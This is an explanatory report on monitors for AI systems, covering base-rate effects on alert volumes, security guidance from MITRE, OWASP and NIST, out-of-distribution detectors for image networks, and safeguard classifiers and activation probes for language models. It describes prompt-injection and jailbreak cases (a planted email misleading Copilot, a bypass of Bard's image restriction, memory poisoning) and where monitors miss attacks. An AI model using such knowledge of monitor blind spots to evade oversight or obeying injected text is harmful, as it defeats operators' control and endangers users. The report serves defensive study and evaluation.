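Suppose an AI service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its monitor has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. The monitor flags 99 of the 100 malicious requests. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. The share of alerts that are real is

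99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) = 0.98%

About 1 alert in 100 is real, even though the monitor is right 99% of the time on both kinds of request. People tend to overlook how rare the problem is to begin with, which is why psychologists and statisticians call the mistake the base-rate fallacy. In general, with p for the share of requests that are malicious:

share of alerts that are real = (p × detection rate) ÷ (p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate)

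When p is tiny, the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate:

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.001% | 70 | 10 | 88% |

A perfect detection rate makes almost no difference. The monitor in the last row misses 30 attacks a day but produces only 80 alerts, which one analyst could review in a working day at five minutes each.

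Axelsson worked through a similar case for a small office network with a couple of dozen users. The network produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. A monitor that detects every intrusion would still need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be real. Axelsson compared this rate with published test results and found that a few detectors came close to it, including the best of the signature detectors in the DARPA tests. The anomaly detectors had false alarm rates several orders of magnitude too high, though their results came from a single study.

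The figures for how often intrusions happen were guesses, as Axelsson acknowledged, and so was the number of false alarms that people would tolerate. Nobody had tested that tolerance for intrusion detection, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that most operators would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its alerts were false. Attackers can exploit this loss of trust. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should try to get past an alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

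In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher returns to Axelsson's argument and calls for researchers to analyse false positives as thoroughly as correct detections. If most false positives come from a few harmless causes, such as a backup program that reads every file at night, engineers may be able to remove many at once.

### Layered screening and human triage

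The more common response is to screen in layers. A cheap monitor checks everything, a slower and more expensive one checks what the first has flagged, and people see only what is left. Suppose the second monitor in the example keeps 95% of the real alerts it receives and 2% of the false ones:

| | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Review time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
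| After the first monitor | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 842 hours |
| After the second monitor | 94 | 200 | 32% | 25 hours |

With the second monitor, the service would need three or four people working eight-hour days to review the alerts, instead of about 105. However, the two monitors together miss six attacks instead of one. Anthropic's two-stage monitor for its programming agent also reduced the number of alerts to review but missed more attacks.

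The second monitor has to achieve those rates on cases the first has already misjudged. If both react to the same alarming words, the second will repeat many of the first one's mistakes and the number of alerts will barely fall. It helps to give the second monitor different information, such as the whole conversation instead of the latest message.

The people who receive the alerts triage them, deciding which need attention first. They can ask a colleague whether a strange transfer was expected, which is often the only way to close Sommer and Paxson's semantic gap. Their time is limited, so it makes sense to spend it where a mistake would do most harm. MITRE similarly advises that AI agents' minor, repetitive tasks may need very little human oversight, but actions with serious consequences may need approval from several people in different organisations.

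### Current guidance for AI services

Companies that run AI services have adopted most of these methods. The most detailed public account of how they did so is MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, which lists attack techniques, real and staged cases, and countermeasures. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase helped to update and expand the catalogue through more than 45 techniques, 10 countermeasures and 20 case studies. Much of the new material concerns language models and agents. MITRE now updates the catalogue every month, whereas the functional safety standards for AI take years to revise.

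OWASP is a non-profit that publishes lists of the most serious software security risks. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* (2025) extends application security to AI agents that plan, use tools and run for long periods. Commentary on the list stresses that a system should be no more autonomous than its task requires, and that its operators should keep a clear view of what it is doing, why, and with which tools.

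NIST, the US government's standards institute, mostly fits AI into its existing cybersecurity framework. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft profile that applies the framework to AI. MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report* combines NIST standards with the ATLAS catalogue to help organisations choose and assess security controls for AI systems.

#### Logging

MITRE recommends that operators log a deployed model's inputs and outputs. For agents, it also recommends logging the intermediate steps and decisions, the data and tools used, any installation commands and the agent's identity. Such a log is close to Denning's audit record, with the agent as the subject, a tool call as the action and a file or account as the object. The main change is that one person's request can now lead to hundreds of actions, so the log has to identify both the agent and who it was working for.

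An agent with enough access to edit its own logs is the modern equivalent of Anderson's clandestine user. The obvious precaution is to keep the records where the agent can't reach them. MITRE says the checks on the inputs and outputs of an agent's tools should likewise run outside the agent.

#### Account-level abuse detection

Some abuse is easier to detect from an account's overall activity than from a single request. In a 2024 case that MITRE calls LLM jacking, criminals used stolen credentials to access language models hosted in the cloud, then set up a relay to give other criminals access. Like Anderson's masquerader, they used valid credentials that belonged to someone else. The extra use can be very large. The security company Sysdig estimated that it could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day for one model in the worst case.

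MITRE advises verifying users' identities, requiring authentication and monitoring queries for misuse. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the American research institute RAND, likewise includes security monitoring and logging among its controls for models built into customer-facing products. Another of its controls is to look for unusual traffic patterns, which may indicate unauthorised access or someone using up resources. None of this advice includes a threshold or a target false alarm rate.

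Counting alerts by account can ease the base-rate problem. Suppose the million requests come in one day from 20,000 accounts that send 50 each, and that five of these accounts each send 20 malicious requests, with no malicious requests from the rest. The operator reviews any account that sets off five alerts in a day. With a 1% false alarm rate, a harmless account sets off one alert every two days on average, and only about 3 of the 19,995 harmless accounts would reach five in a day. The malicious accounts would set off about 20 each. The operator would therefore review about eight accounts, five of them malicious, instead of 10,098 requests.

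Real monitors will do worse than this because false alarms cluster by user. A toxicologist, for example, may set off the same alert all day. The operator also has to tolerate the first four malicious requests from each account, which is unacceptable if one is enough to cause serious harm. An attacker who knows about the threshold can open 100 accounts and send one malicious request from each.

#### Screening for prompt injection

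Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. The attacker may type it in directly or hide it in something the model will read later. In 2024, researchers from the security company Zenity demonstrated the hidden kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that searches a user's email. According to MITRE, they sent an email containing false bank details for a supplier and instructions for Copilot to rely only on that email and cite it as a source. A user who asked Copilot for the supplier's details before making a transfer would get the attackers' account number, with a citation that made it look reliable.

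Screening only what the user types would miss this, because the user's question is harmless. MITRE therefore recommends checks, which it calls guardrails, on the user's prompt, the documents the system retrieves, tool calls and their results, and the final answer. Some guardrails are fixed rules, such as blocklists and permission checks, which work much like signatures. Others use classifiers or language models to review the content.

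A fixed rule can fail when one of its assumptions is wrong. Google's chatbot Bard restricted where images in its answers could load from, which should have prevented an attacker from sending a conversation out in an image's web address. Researchers got past the restriction by putting their script on a domain that Google owned.

Since some injections will get through, MITRE also suggests limiting what an agent can do once it has read untrusted material. The system can block automatic tool use or ask the user to confirm each action. Both measures depend only on where the text came from, which is much easier to establish than whether it contains an attack. However, an email assistant reads untrusted material nearly all the time, and users who have to confirm every action may start approving without looking.

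#### Incident response

A security team's work often begins with an alert. NIST's incident response guide, revised in April 2025, treats detection, response and recovery as parts of an organisation's continuous risk management, with lessons from each incident used to improve preparation. For an AI service, the response might include cancelling a stolen key, suspending an account, disconnecting a tool and searching the logs for other victims.

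If an agent keeps a memory between sessions, blocking an attacker's account won't remove an instruction the attacker has planted there. MITRE therefore advises operators to record the source of each memory and keep known-good earlier versions, so that they can quarantine or undo suspicious changes. It also advises them to add guardrail failures to their policies, tests and detection rules. Cunningham and Dotter describe a new rapid-response report that analyses major incidents soon after they happen and is meant to spread such lessons between organisations.

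### How the two traditions compare

Security guidance provides no better evidence than functional safety standards that monitors work. MITRE grades attack techniques by the strength of the evidence for them, as feasible, demonstrated or realised, where "realised" means that someone has used the technique in a real attack. It does not grade its countermeasures this way, and an operator could adopt them all without learning what share of attacks they stop.

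Safety engineers and security teams need different kinds of evidence because they expect different kinds of problems. A safety engineer can calculate how long a car needs to stop and test the brakes against that figure. A security team can't predict what an attacker will try next, so it relies more on past attacks, on people paid to attempt new ones, and on records good enough to reconstruct what went wrong. The table gives the typical case for each tradition.

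| | Functional safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed cause | Faults, inadequate performance and unsuitable conditions, none of which adapt to the monitor | People who attack or misuse the system and may adapt to the monitor |
| Unit watched | A physical condition, or a single model input or output | A request, session, account or series of tool calls |
| Response | Switch automatically to a trusted controller, as in Simplex, or to a safe state | Block or restrict the activity, then investigate, contain the damage and update the defences |
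| Time allowed | A deadline worked out in advance from the physics, often a second or less | Before the action runs, if the monitor is to block it; hours or days for an investigation |
| Evidence demanded | A hazard analysis, a specified limit on dangerous failures, and tests or proofs that the system meets it | Resistance to known attacks and to skilled testers, and logs that allow investigators to reconstruct an incident |

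## Experiments with monitors for image recognition

Experiments can supply the detection rates that standards and guidance leave out, and image recognition suits such experiments because large collections of labelled images exist. A researcher can run a network on thousands of images, count its errors and see which of them a monitor flags. Most monitors in these experiments were first developed to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. Researchers have since disagreed about whether monitors should detect unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers.

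### Four ways to score an image

An image classifier gives each category a raw score, also called a logit. A function called softmax then converts the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

softmax probability of a category = e^(its raw score) ÷ the sum of e^(raw score) over all categories

The simplest monitor uses the largest of these numbers, the maximum softmax probability. Suppose a network gives an image raw scores of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck:

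e⁵ + e² + e¹ = 148.4 + 7.4 + 2.7 = 158.5

maximum softmax probability = 148.4 ÷ 158.5 = 0.94

With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor accepts the answer "cat".

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested this score on both wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the AUROC was 93% for telling right answers from wrong ones and 95% for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of other scenes. The score is useful for ranking images, but misleading if read as the chance that an answer is right. The network's wrong answers had an average probability of 80%, and a network for reading handwritten digits gave random noise an average of 91%.

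Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. An image with raw scores of 1, −2 and −3 also gets 0.94, although the network found much weaker evidence for every category. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed for this purpose, keeps that information:

energy = −log(the sum of e^(raw score) over all categories)

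The first image has an energy of −5.07 and the second −1.07. Training tends to lower the energy of training images, so the monitor flags images whose energy is too high. In a real example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 image and a photographed house number had nearly the same maximum softmax probability (1.00 and 0.99) but different energies (−11.19 and −7.11).

Liu and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. Averaged over six test sets, softmax then missed 51% of OOD images and energy missed 33%, though softmax had the higher AUROC on two of the six. One weakness of energy, according to *TriScore* (2026), is that some categories tend to get high raw scores whatever the image shows. *TriScore* corrects for this by subtracting each category's average raw score before computing the energy.

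The other two methods look inside the network. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's internal values, or features, lie from those of a typical image in the nearest category:

distance = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the list of features for the new image, μ is the average for a category, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. If the features vary independently, the distance can be calculated by dividing each feature's difference from the average by its standard deviation, squaring the results, and adding them up. Suppose a category averages 2 on one feature and 3 on another, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An image at (4, 3) has a distance of (2 ÷ 1)² = 4. An image at (2, 3.5) is closer to the average on a graph, but its distance is (0.5 ÷ 0.1)² = 25, because the second feature rarely varies that much.

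*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) tested this on a CIFAR-10 network, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. At a 5% false alarm rate, softmax detected 32% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis distance detected 55%. Two refinements to the Mahalanobis distance raised its detection rate to 96%. One nudges each image slightly towards the nearest category before measuring, and the other combines distances from several layers. Both make the monitor more dependent on access to the network.

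A box monitor is easier to picture. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, build one like this:

1. Run the network on its training images and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each category, record the lowest and highest value of every neuron in a chosen layer. These limits form a box.
3. In use, let the network choose a category, then check whether the new image's values fall inside that category's box.
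4. If any value falls outside, reject the answer.

In their small example with two neurons, the images in one category gave values from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. If the network put a new image with values of 0.03 and 0.45 in that category, the monitor would reject it because the second value is outside its range. The monitor never rejects an image used to build it, but a box can contain a lot of empty space where an unfamiliar image might land. Henzinger and colleagues reduce this space by sorting each category's images into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each cluster. Enlarging the boxes adds empty space, which leads to fewer false alarms but more misses.

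| Monitor | What it reads from the network | What its designers need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Category probabilities | Familiar images for setting a threshold |
| Energy | Raw scores | Familiar images for setting a threshold |
| Mahalanobis distance | Values in one or more internal layers | Labelled training images, and a threshold |
| Boxes | Values in an internal layer, and the chosen category | Labelled training images |

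None of these basic versions requires retraining the network. But a company can't use any of them if it rents a model through a service that returns only the predicted category.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

OOD detection rests on the idea that a network does well on inputs like its training data and badly on others. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor's real goal is to find the inputs that the model gets wrong, and that OOD detection is only a rough substitute for this. Even a good OOD detector rejects unfamiliar images that the network gets right and accepts familiar ones that the network gets wrong. They introduced the term out-of-model-scope (OMS) for the inputs that a model gets wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already measured how well both wrong answers and OOD inputs can be detected, but treated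 these as separate tasks.

The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images is also hard to draw. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% at double brightness, 55.2% at triple and 37.9% at quadruple. Treating the images at double brightness as OOD means rejecting a set that the network mostly classifies correctly. In a test with 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 at double brightness, the network would make about 63 errors on the first group and 196 on the second. A perfect OOD detector would reject the whole second group, catching 196 of the 259 errors (76%) but also discarding 804 correct answers.

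Guérin and colleagues ran a larger version of this test. They treated three image collections as familiar and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained new categories, three had changes in brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained images altered to fool the network. With two networks, this made 54 scenarios. Because the researchers knew which set each image came from, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count the network errors it caught.

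With new categories, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median scenario, missing those on ordinary images. This should be the easiest case, because the network has no correct answer to give for a new category and every rejection is justified. The detector did worse on the other two kinds of OOD set, where it also rejected many correct answers.

The same team then compared six real monitors, including the four described above, and the ranking depended on what they counted. The box monitor caught the largest share of wrong answers but did not stand out at spotting OOD images. For the other five monitors, the team chose the thresholds that best balanced catches against false alarms, which is harder to do before anyone has seen the failures. They also confirmed that the box method benefits from leaving out training images that the network misclassifies, which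 raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of rejections that were justified.

A detector that spots OOD images well can fail to spot errors on familiar ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured the two abilities separately. GRAM, a method that uses statistics from many layers of the network, had an AUROC of about 90% for OOD images but 50% for errors, which is no better than chance. Maximum softmax probability reached 85% for errors, but only 68% for telling OOD images from familiar ones that the network had misclassified.

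A designer may still prefer to reject unfamiliar inputs as a precaution, if they are rare enough. The network may classify one strange image correctly by luck, which gives an engineer little evidence that it will get the next one right. Guérin and colleagues themselves want OOD images in the test sets, and would judge the monitor by whether it catches the network's errors on them.

The definition of OMS also varies between papers. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the original meaning, in which an input is OMS if the network gets it wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies "out-of-model-scope" to an input that fails to activate the internal features the network is known to rely on. By that definition, an input can be out of scope even when the network's answer is right.

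### Hazard removed and availability lost

Counting wrong answers treats them all as equally harmful. A car that reads a 30 sign as a 20 will drive too slowly, but one that reads a stop sign as a 30 may hit someone. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that can take such differences into account. Each image gets a safety score and a mission score, based on what happens to the system afterwards:

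Safety Gain = average of (safety with the monitor − safety without it)

Residual Hazard = average of (safety with a perfect model − safety with the monitor)

Availability Cost = average of (mission score without the monitor − mission score with it)

If all wrong answers are equally harmful and all needless rejections are equally disruptive, the three measures become proportions of all images. Safety Gain is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual Hazard is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability Cost is the share that the model gets right and the monitor rejects. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard then add up to the model's error rate.

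Evaluators usually can't calculate everything that follows from an answer, so they have to approximate it, and the approximation can change their verdict. Guerin and colleagues showed this with 53 simulated drives in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. They added image faults such as smoke, sun flare and noise. The monitor stopped the car if the contrast was too low or if detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next.

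| What the evaluators counted | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in individual images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard by the first count, with little loss. It prevented half of the collisions by the second count, but cut driving time by 80%. The results differ partly because an alarm ended the drive. A false alarm in frame 44 of a 220-frame drive loses the remaining 176 frames, even if the monitor is right about every other image. A real car could set off again, so the 80% is probably too high. But the simulated car stopped instantly, so the monitor prevented more collisions than it would on a road.

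In the experiment with a drone that has to land in a city, the monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when measured by the number of unsafe landing patches, but only about a third when measured by where the drone would actually land. The Safety Gain for a single landing can even be negative, because a false alarm rules out a safe place to land.

### Three monitors on one runway detector

Dario and colleagues used the simple form of these measures in April 2026 to compare monitors for an aircraft camera system that finds the runway. They divide troublesome inputs into three groups:

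- ODD violations are images taken outside the conditions the system was designed for.
- OOD threats are images within those conditions but unlike the training data.
- In-distribution errors are images that resemble the training data but that the network still gets wrong.

Dario and colleagues assign one kind of monitor to each group. The OMS monitor is meant for in-distribution errors, although it can also catch errors from the other two groups. They reclassify many existing methods, including softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and box monitors, as OMS monitors because these methods all read something the network has produced. They reason that an odd internal value could come from an odd image or from the network misreading a normal one. They reserve the name OOD monitor for methods that examine only the input.

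The training images came from Google Earth Studio, software that renders aerial views. Of the 12,212 available images, 64% met the system's ODD, and the researchers discarded the rest. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The network made errors on 20.2% of the test images by missing the runway, locating it too inaccurately or detecting one that wasn't there.

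The three monitors were deliberately simple:

- ODD monitor: it checks the aircraft's position and attitude against fixed limits. The aircraft must be 0.08 to 3 nautical miles out, for example, and tilted sideways by no more than 10 degrees. It can't check the weather, because the dataset has no weather records.
- OOD monitor: it measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are). It rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images.
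- OMS monitor: it draws boxes around the raw scores that the network produced for correct detections in training.

The first three columns of figures below come from Dario and colleagues. The last two follow from them, given the 20.2% error rate.

| Monitors | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – | – |
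| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% |
| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. Together, the three monitors catch about half of the errors. However, the last column shows that the ODD and OOD monitors are barely better than a monitor that rejects images at random, which would have equal detection and false alarm rates. The nearly additive gains are also not strong evidence that the monitors are useful together, because three random monitors would also catch mostly different errors.

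Out of every 1,000 images, the full set of monitors accepts 592, of which 105 are misclassified. That lowers the error rate from 20.2% without monitors to 17.7% among accepted images, but the monitors also reject 311 correctly classified images. The OMS monitor is clearly the best of the three at separating errors from correct answers. About 38% of the images it rejects are misclassified, nearly twice the share in the whole test set.

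This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject images outside the ODD even if the network gets them right. Dario and colleagues write that availability is still too low for safety-critical use, and they call false alarms a major open problem for all three approaches.

#### Fog, blur and noise

In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the test images in five ways, at three levels of severity. The aircraft's position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor had nothing new to detect, and they tested only the other two monitors. The selected results below are percentages of all images in each condition.

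| Corruption | Network errors | Errors caught by OOD monitor | Correct answers rejected by OOD monitor | Errors caught by OMS monitor | Correct answers rejected by OMS monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, medium | 45.1 | 44.6 | 53.7 | 12.8 | 9.0 |
| Fog, medium | 26.1 | 19.9 | 58.7 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Gaussian noise, large | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

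The OOD monitor looks excellent on brightness and noise because it rejects nearly everything. It rejects every image in five of the fifteen conditions. This is sensible for large amounts of noise, since the network is wrong four times out of five. In medium fog, however, the network is right on almost three quarters of the images, and the monitor rejects most of those too. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice.

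Both monitors performed poorly on frosted blur, which makes an image look as if it were seen through frosted glass. The blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, but the OOD monitor caught fewer than one in six errors. This monitor can detect a change only if the change affects one of its four measurements. Brightness is one of the four, which partly explains why the monitor did well on images with altered brightness.

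The OMS monitor performed poorly on nearly all the damaged images. Dario and colleagues suggest that whatever disturbs the network also disturbs a monitor that depends on it, and recommend putting the OOD monitor first so that the OMS monitor checks only the images that pass. The OMS monitor may also have struggled because a box monitor of this kind checks the scores of detected objects, so if noise hides the runway completely, it may have no detection to check.

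### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

Benchmarks let researchers compare many detectors on the same images. A survey, *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), explains the usual distinction between near-OOD images, which show new categories similar to the known ones, and far-OOD images, whose content is very different from the known categories. For example, a dog breed missing from the training data would be near-OOD, while a handwritten digit would be far-OOD.

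The distance has a large effect on the miss rate. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on networks for ImageNet-1k, a standard image collection with 1,000 categories. For one of the strongest networks, the best detector on each of 14 existing test sets had a miss rate between 1.2%, on a set of plants, and 48.2%, on the hardest set, at a 5% false alarm rate.

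They then built a harder test from mislabelled ImageNet images. Some images in the dataset belong to none of its 1,000 categories, such as a Denison barb (a fish) labelled as an electric ray. Annotators checked these images and kept 655 that they could confidently identify as something else. The best detector for the same network missed 65% of them, and no pairing of the eight conventional networks with the 21 detectors missed fewer than 64%. The AUROC was 84%, slightly higher than on the hardest of the older sets, so AUROC alone would not have shown the difference. People had already mislabelled these images, so they are harder than most images a deployed system would encounter.

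Networks that match images to written descriptions missed fewer unknown objects when they could also choose from names outside the known categories. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model to name about 20 close relatives of each known category, and the lowest miss rate fell to 51%. It fell to 6% when they supplied the correct names of the unknown objects, which suggests that the networks could tell these objects apart, but only if somebody had thought of them beforehand.

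A detector's ranking also depends on the network it monitors. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, ResNet-50, that differed only in their training. No detector was best on every version. SCALE had the best average rank and did well on the standard version, but its performance varied widely on others. Training methods that raised accuracy above the standard 76% tended to make OOD detection slightly worse. A company that switches to a more accurate network therefore has to test its monitor again.

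In object detection, the network may also overlook an object altogether. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) measures this separately from cases where the network mistakes an unknown object for a known one, using near, far and "farther" objects. For road scenes, *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests a monitor on five benchmarks containing animals, unusual vehicles, boxes and debris. The monitor learns from street scenes with objects from other photographs pasted in at random. Real debris has shadows and sits on the road, so the monitor has to be tested on these separate benchmarks and not only on pasted objects.

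### Conditions missing from the test set

A test can measure a monitor only under the conditions its designers included. In the runway experiment, the OOD monitor missed almost none of the roughly 700 errors caused by a small amount of noise, so its miss rate on that particular noise is probably below 1%. That rate may not hold for water droplets on the lens or a runway half covered by snow, and the poor result on frosted blur shows that performance on one corruption can be a bad predictor of performance on another. Adding more images of the same 79 runways would make the measured rates more precise but would not show how the monitor performs under untested conditions.

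The designers also choose the mix of images. In the earlier example with equal numbers of ordinary and brightened images, a perfect OOD detector caught 76% of the network's errors. If only 1 image in 100 were brightened, the same detector on the same network would catch about 3%, because nearly all the errors would be on ordinary images. To predict a monitor's benefit, an engineer needs to know how often each condition occurs in deployment, which a benchmark can't show. *SABRE* (2026) points to a common assumption that a detector's benchmark performance is stable and will carry over to deployment.

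Most of these experiments also test monitors on one image at a time. An aircraft on approach takes a long series of similar images, and an error in one is likely to recur in the next. Failing to recognize the runway for ten seconds may be dangerous even if failing for a single frame is harmless, and two monitors with the same detection rate could differ greatly in how often they let an error last that long.

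## Experiments with monitors for language models and AI agents

A language model's answer rarely has a single correct label, so researchers can't simply count errors as they do with image classifiers. Instead, they pay people to attack the system, write harmful and harmless prompts for it, or label records of agents at work by hand. The monitors they test this way read the conversation, the model's internal activations, its written reasoning or the actions it is about to take.

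### Safeguard classifiers

A safeguard classifier is itself a language model, trained to score text for prohibited content. Anthropic described its version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It works like this:

1. The designers write a "constitution" that lists prohibited and permitted kinds of content.
2. They use it to generate a large set of artificial examples of both.
3. They train one classifier for prompts and another for answers.
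4. In use, the first classifier scores the user's prompt, and the second scores the answer while the model is still writing it. If either score crosses its threshold, the system blocks the exchange.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version needed 23% more computing and refused 0.38% of live requests. Its second classifier judged the answer without seeing the question, so it could miss harmful answers that look harmless on their own. The Anthropic researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

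To test it, they paid people to look for universal jailbreaks, meaning strategies that work on most questions in a field. The eight target questions were all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. They then built and tested two cheaper systems.

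| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Live requests refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

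The last system is the one Anthropic considers ready for production. An activation probe, explained below, checks every exchange with almost no extra compute and sends about 5.5% of them to a full classifier. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average of the probe and classifier scores, so a classifier score that strongly indicates a harmless exchange can outweigh a slightly high probe score.

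The reduction in compute is large and credible. The gain in robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The protected models and some of the questions and rewards also differed. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the original 0.38%, but their rebuilt version of the older system had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of that improvement probably has little to do with the new design.

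These figures are not detection rates, because the attackers kept trying until something worked. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can also reuse it on other questions. One success in 198,000 queries took 30 hours of work, which may be a serious obstacle for an amateur but a minor one for an organised group. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

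The tests contain only attacks, apart from the ordinary traffic used to measure refusals. The monitors respond by blocking, which leaves a chatbot close to a safe state because no action continues after the text stops.

### Activation probes

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a long list of internal values for each one. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads those values. The simplest kind multiplies each value by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

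score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of internal values, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. With two values, x = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. A standard function turns this score into a probability of 0.82 that the text is harmful. A probe learns from labelled examples of both harmful and harmless text, whereas the box monitors for images, which also read internal values, learn only what correct cases look like.

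A probe reads values that the protected model has already computed, so it adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a mid-sized open model. Even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. On a fixed set of about 7,000 attack exchanges, their best probe missed about 1.4% at a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary chats. It flagged more harmless scientific questions than the full classifiers did. But its mistakes overlapped less with a classifier's than two classifiers' mistakes did with each other, so combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

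#### Long prompts

A probe produces one score per token, and the designer has to combine thousands of scores into a single decision. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and ten neighbouring tokens are harmful and score 5 while the rest score −1. The average is −0.94, so the prompt passes. A monitor that uses the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens gets 5 and catches it. But a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens contains about 900,000 ten-token windows, and any of them could score high by chance.

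In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches at Google DeepMind. Their probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from security professionals' everyday questions. They trained the probes below without long prompts, because training on those cost about 22 times as much. The table compares two of these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to act as a monitor.

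| | Average over all tokens | Highest ten-token window | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarm rate** | | | |
| Ordinary short coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Miss rate** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
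| Attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
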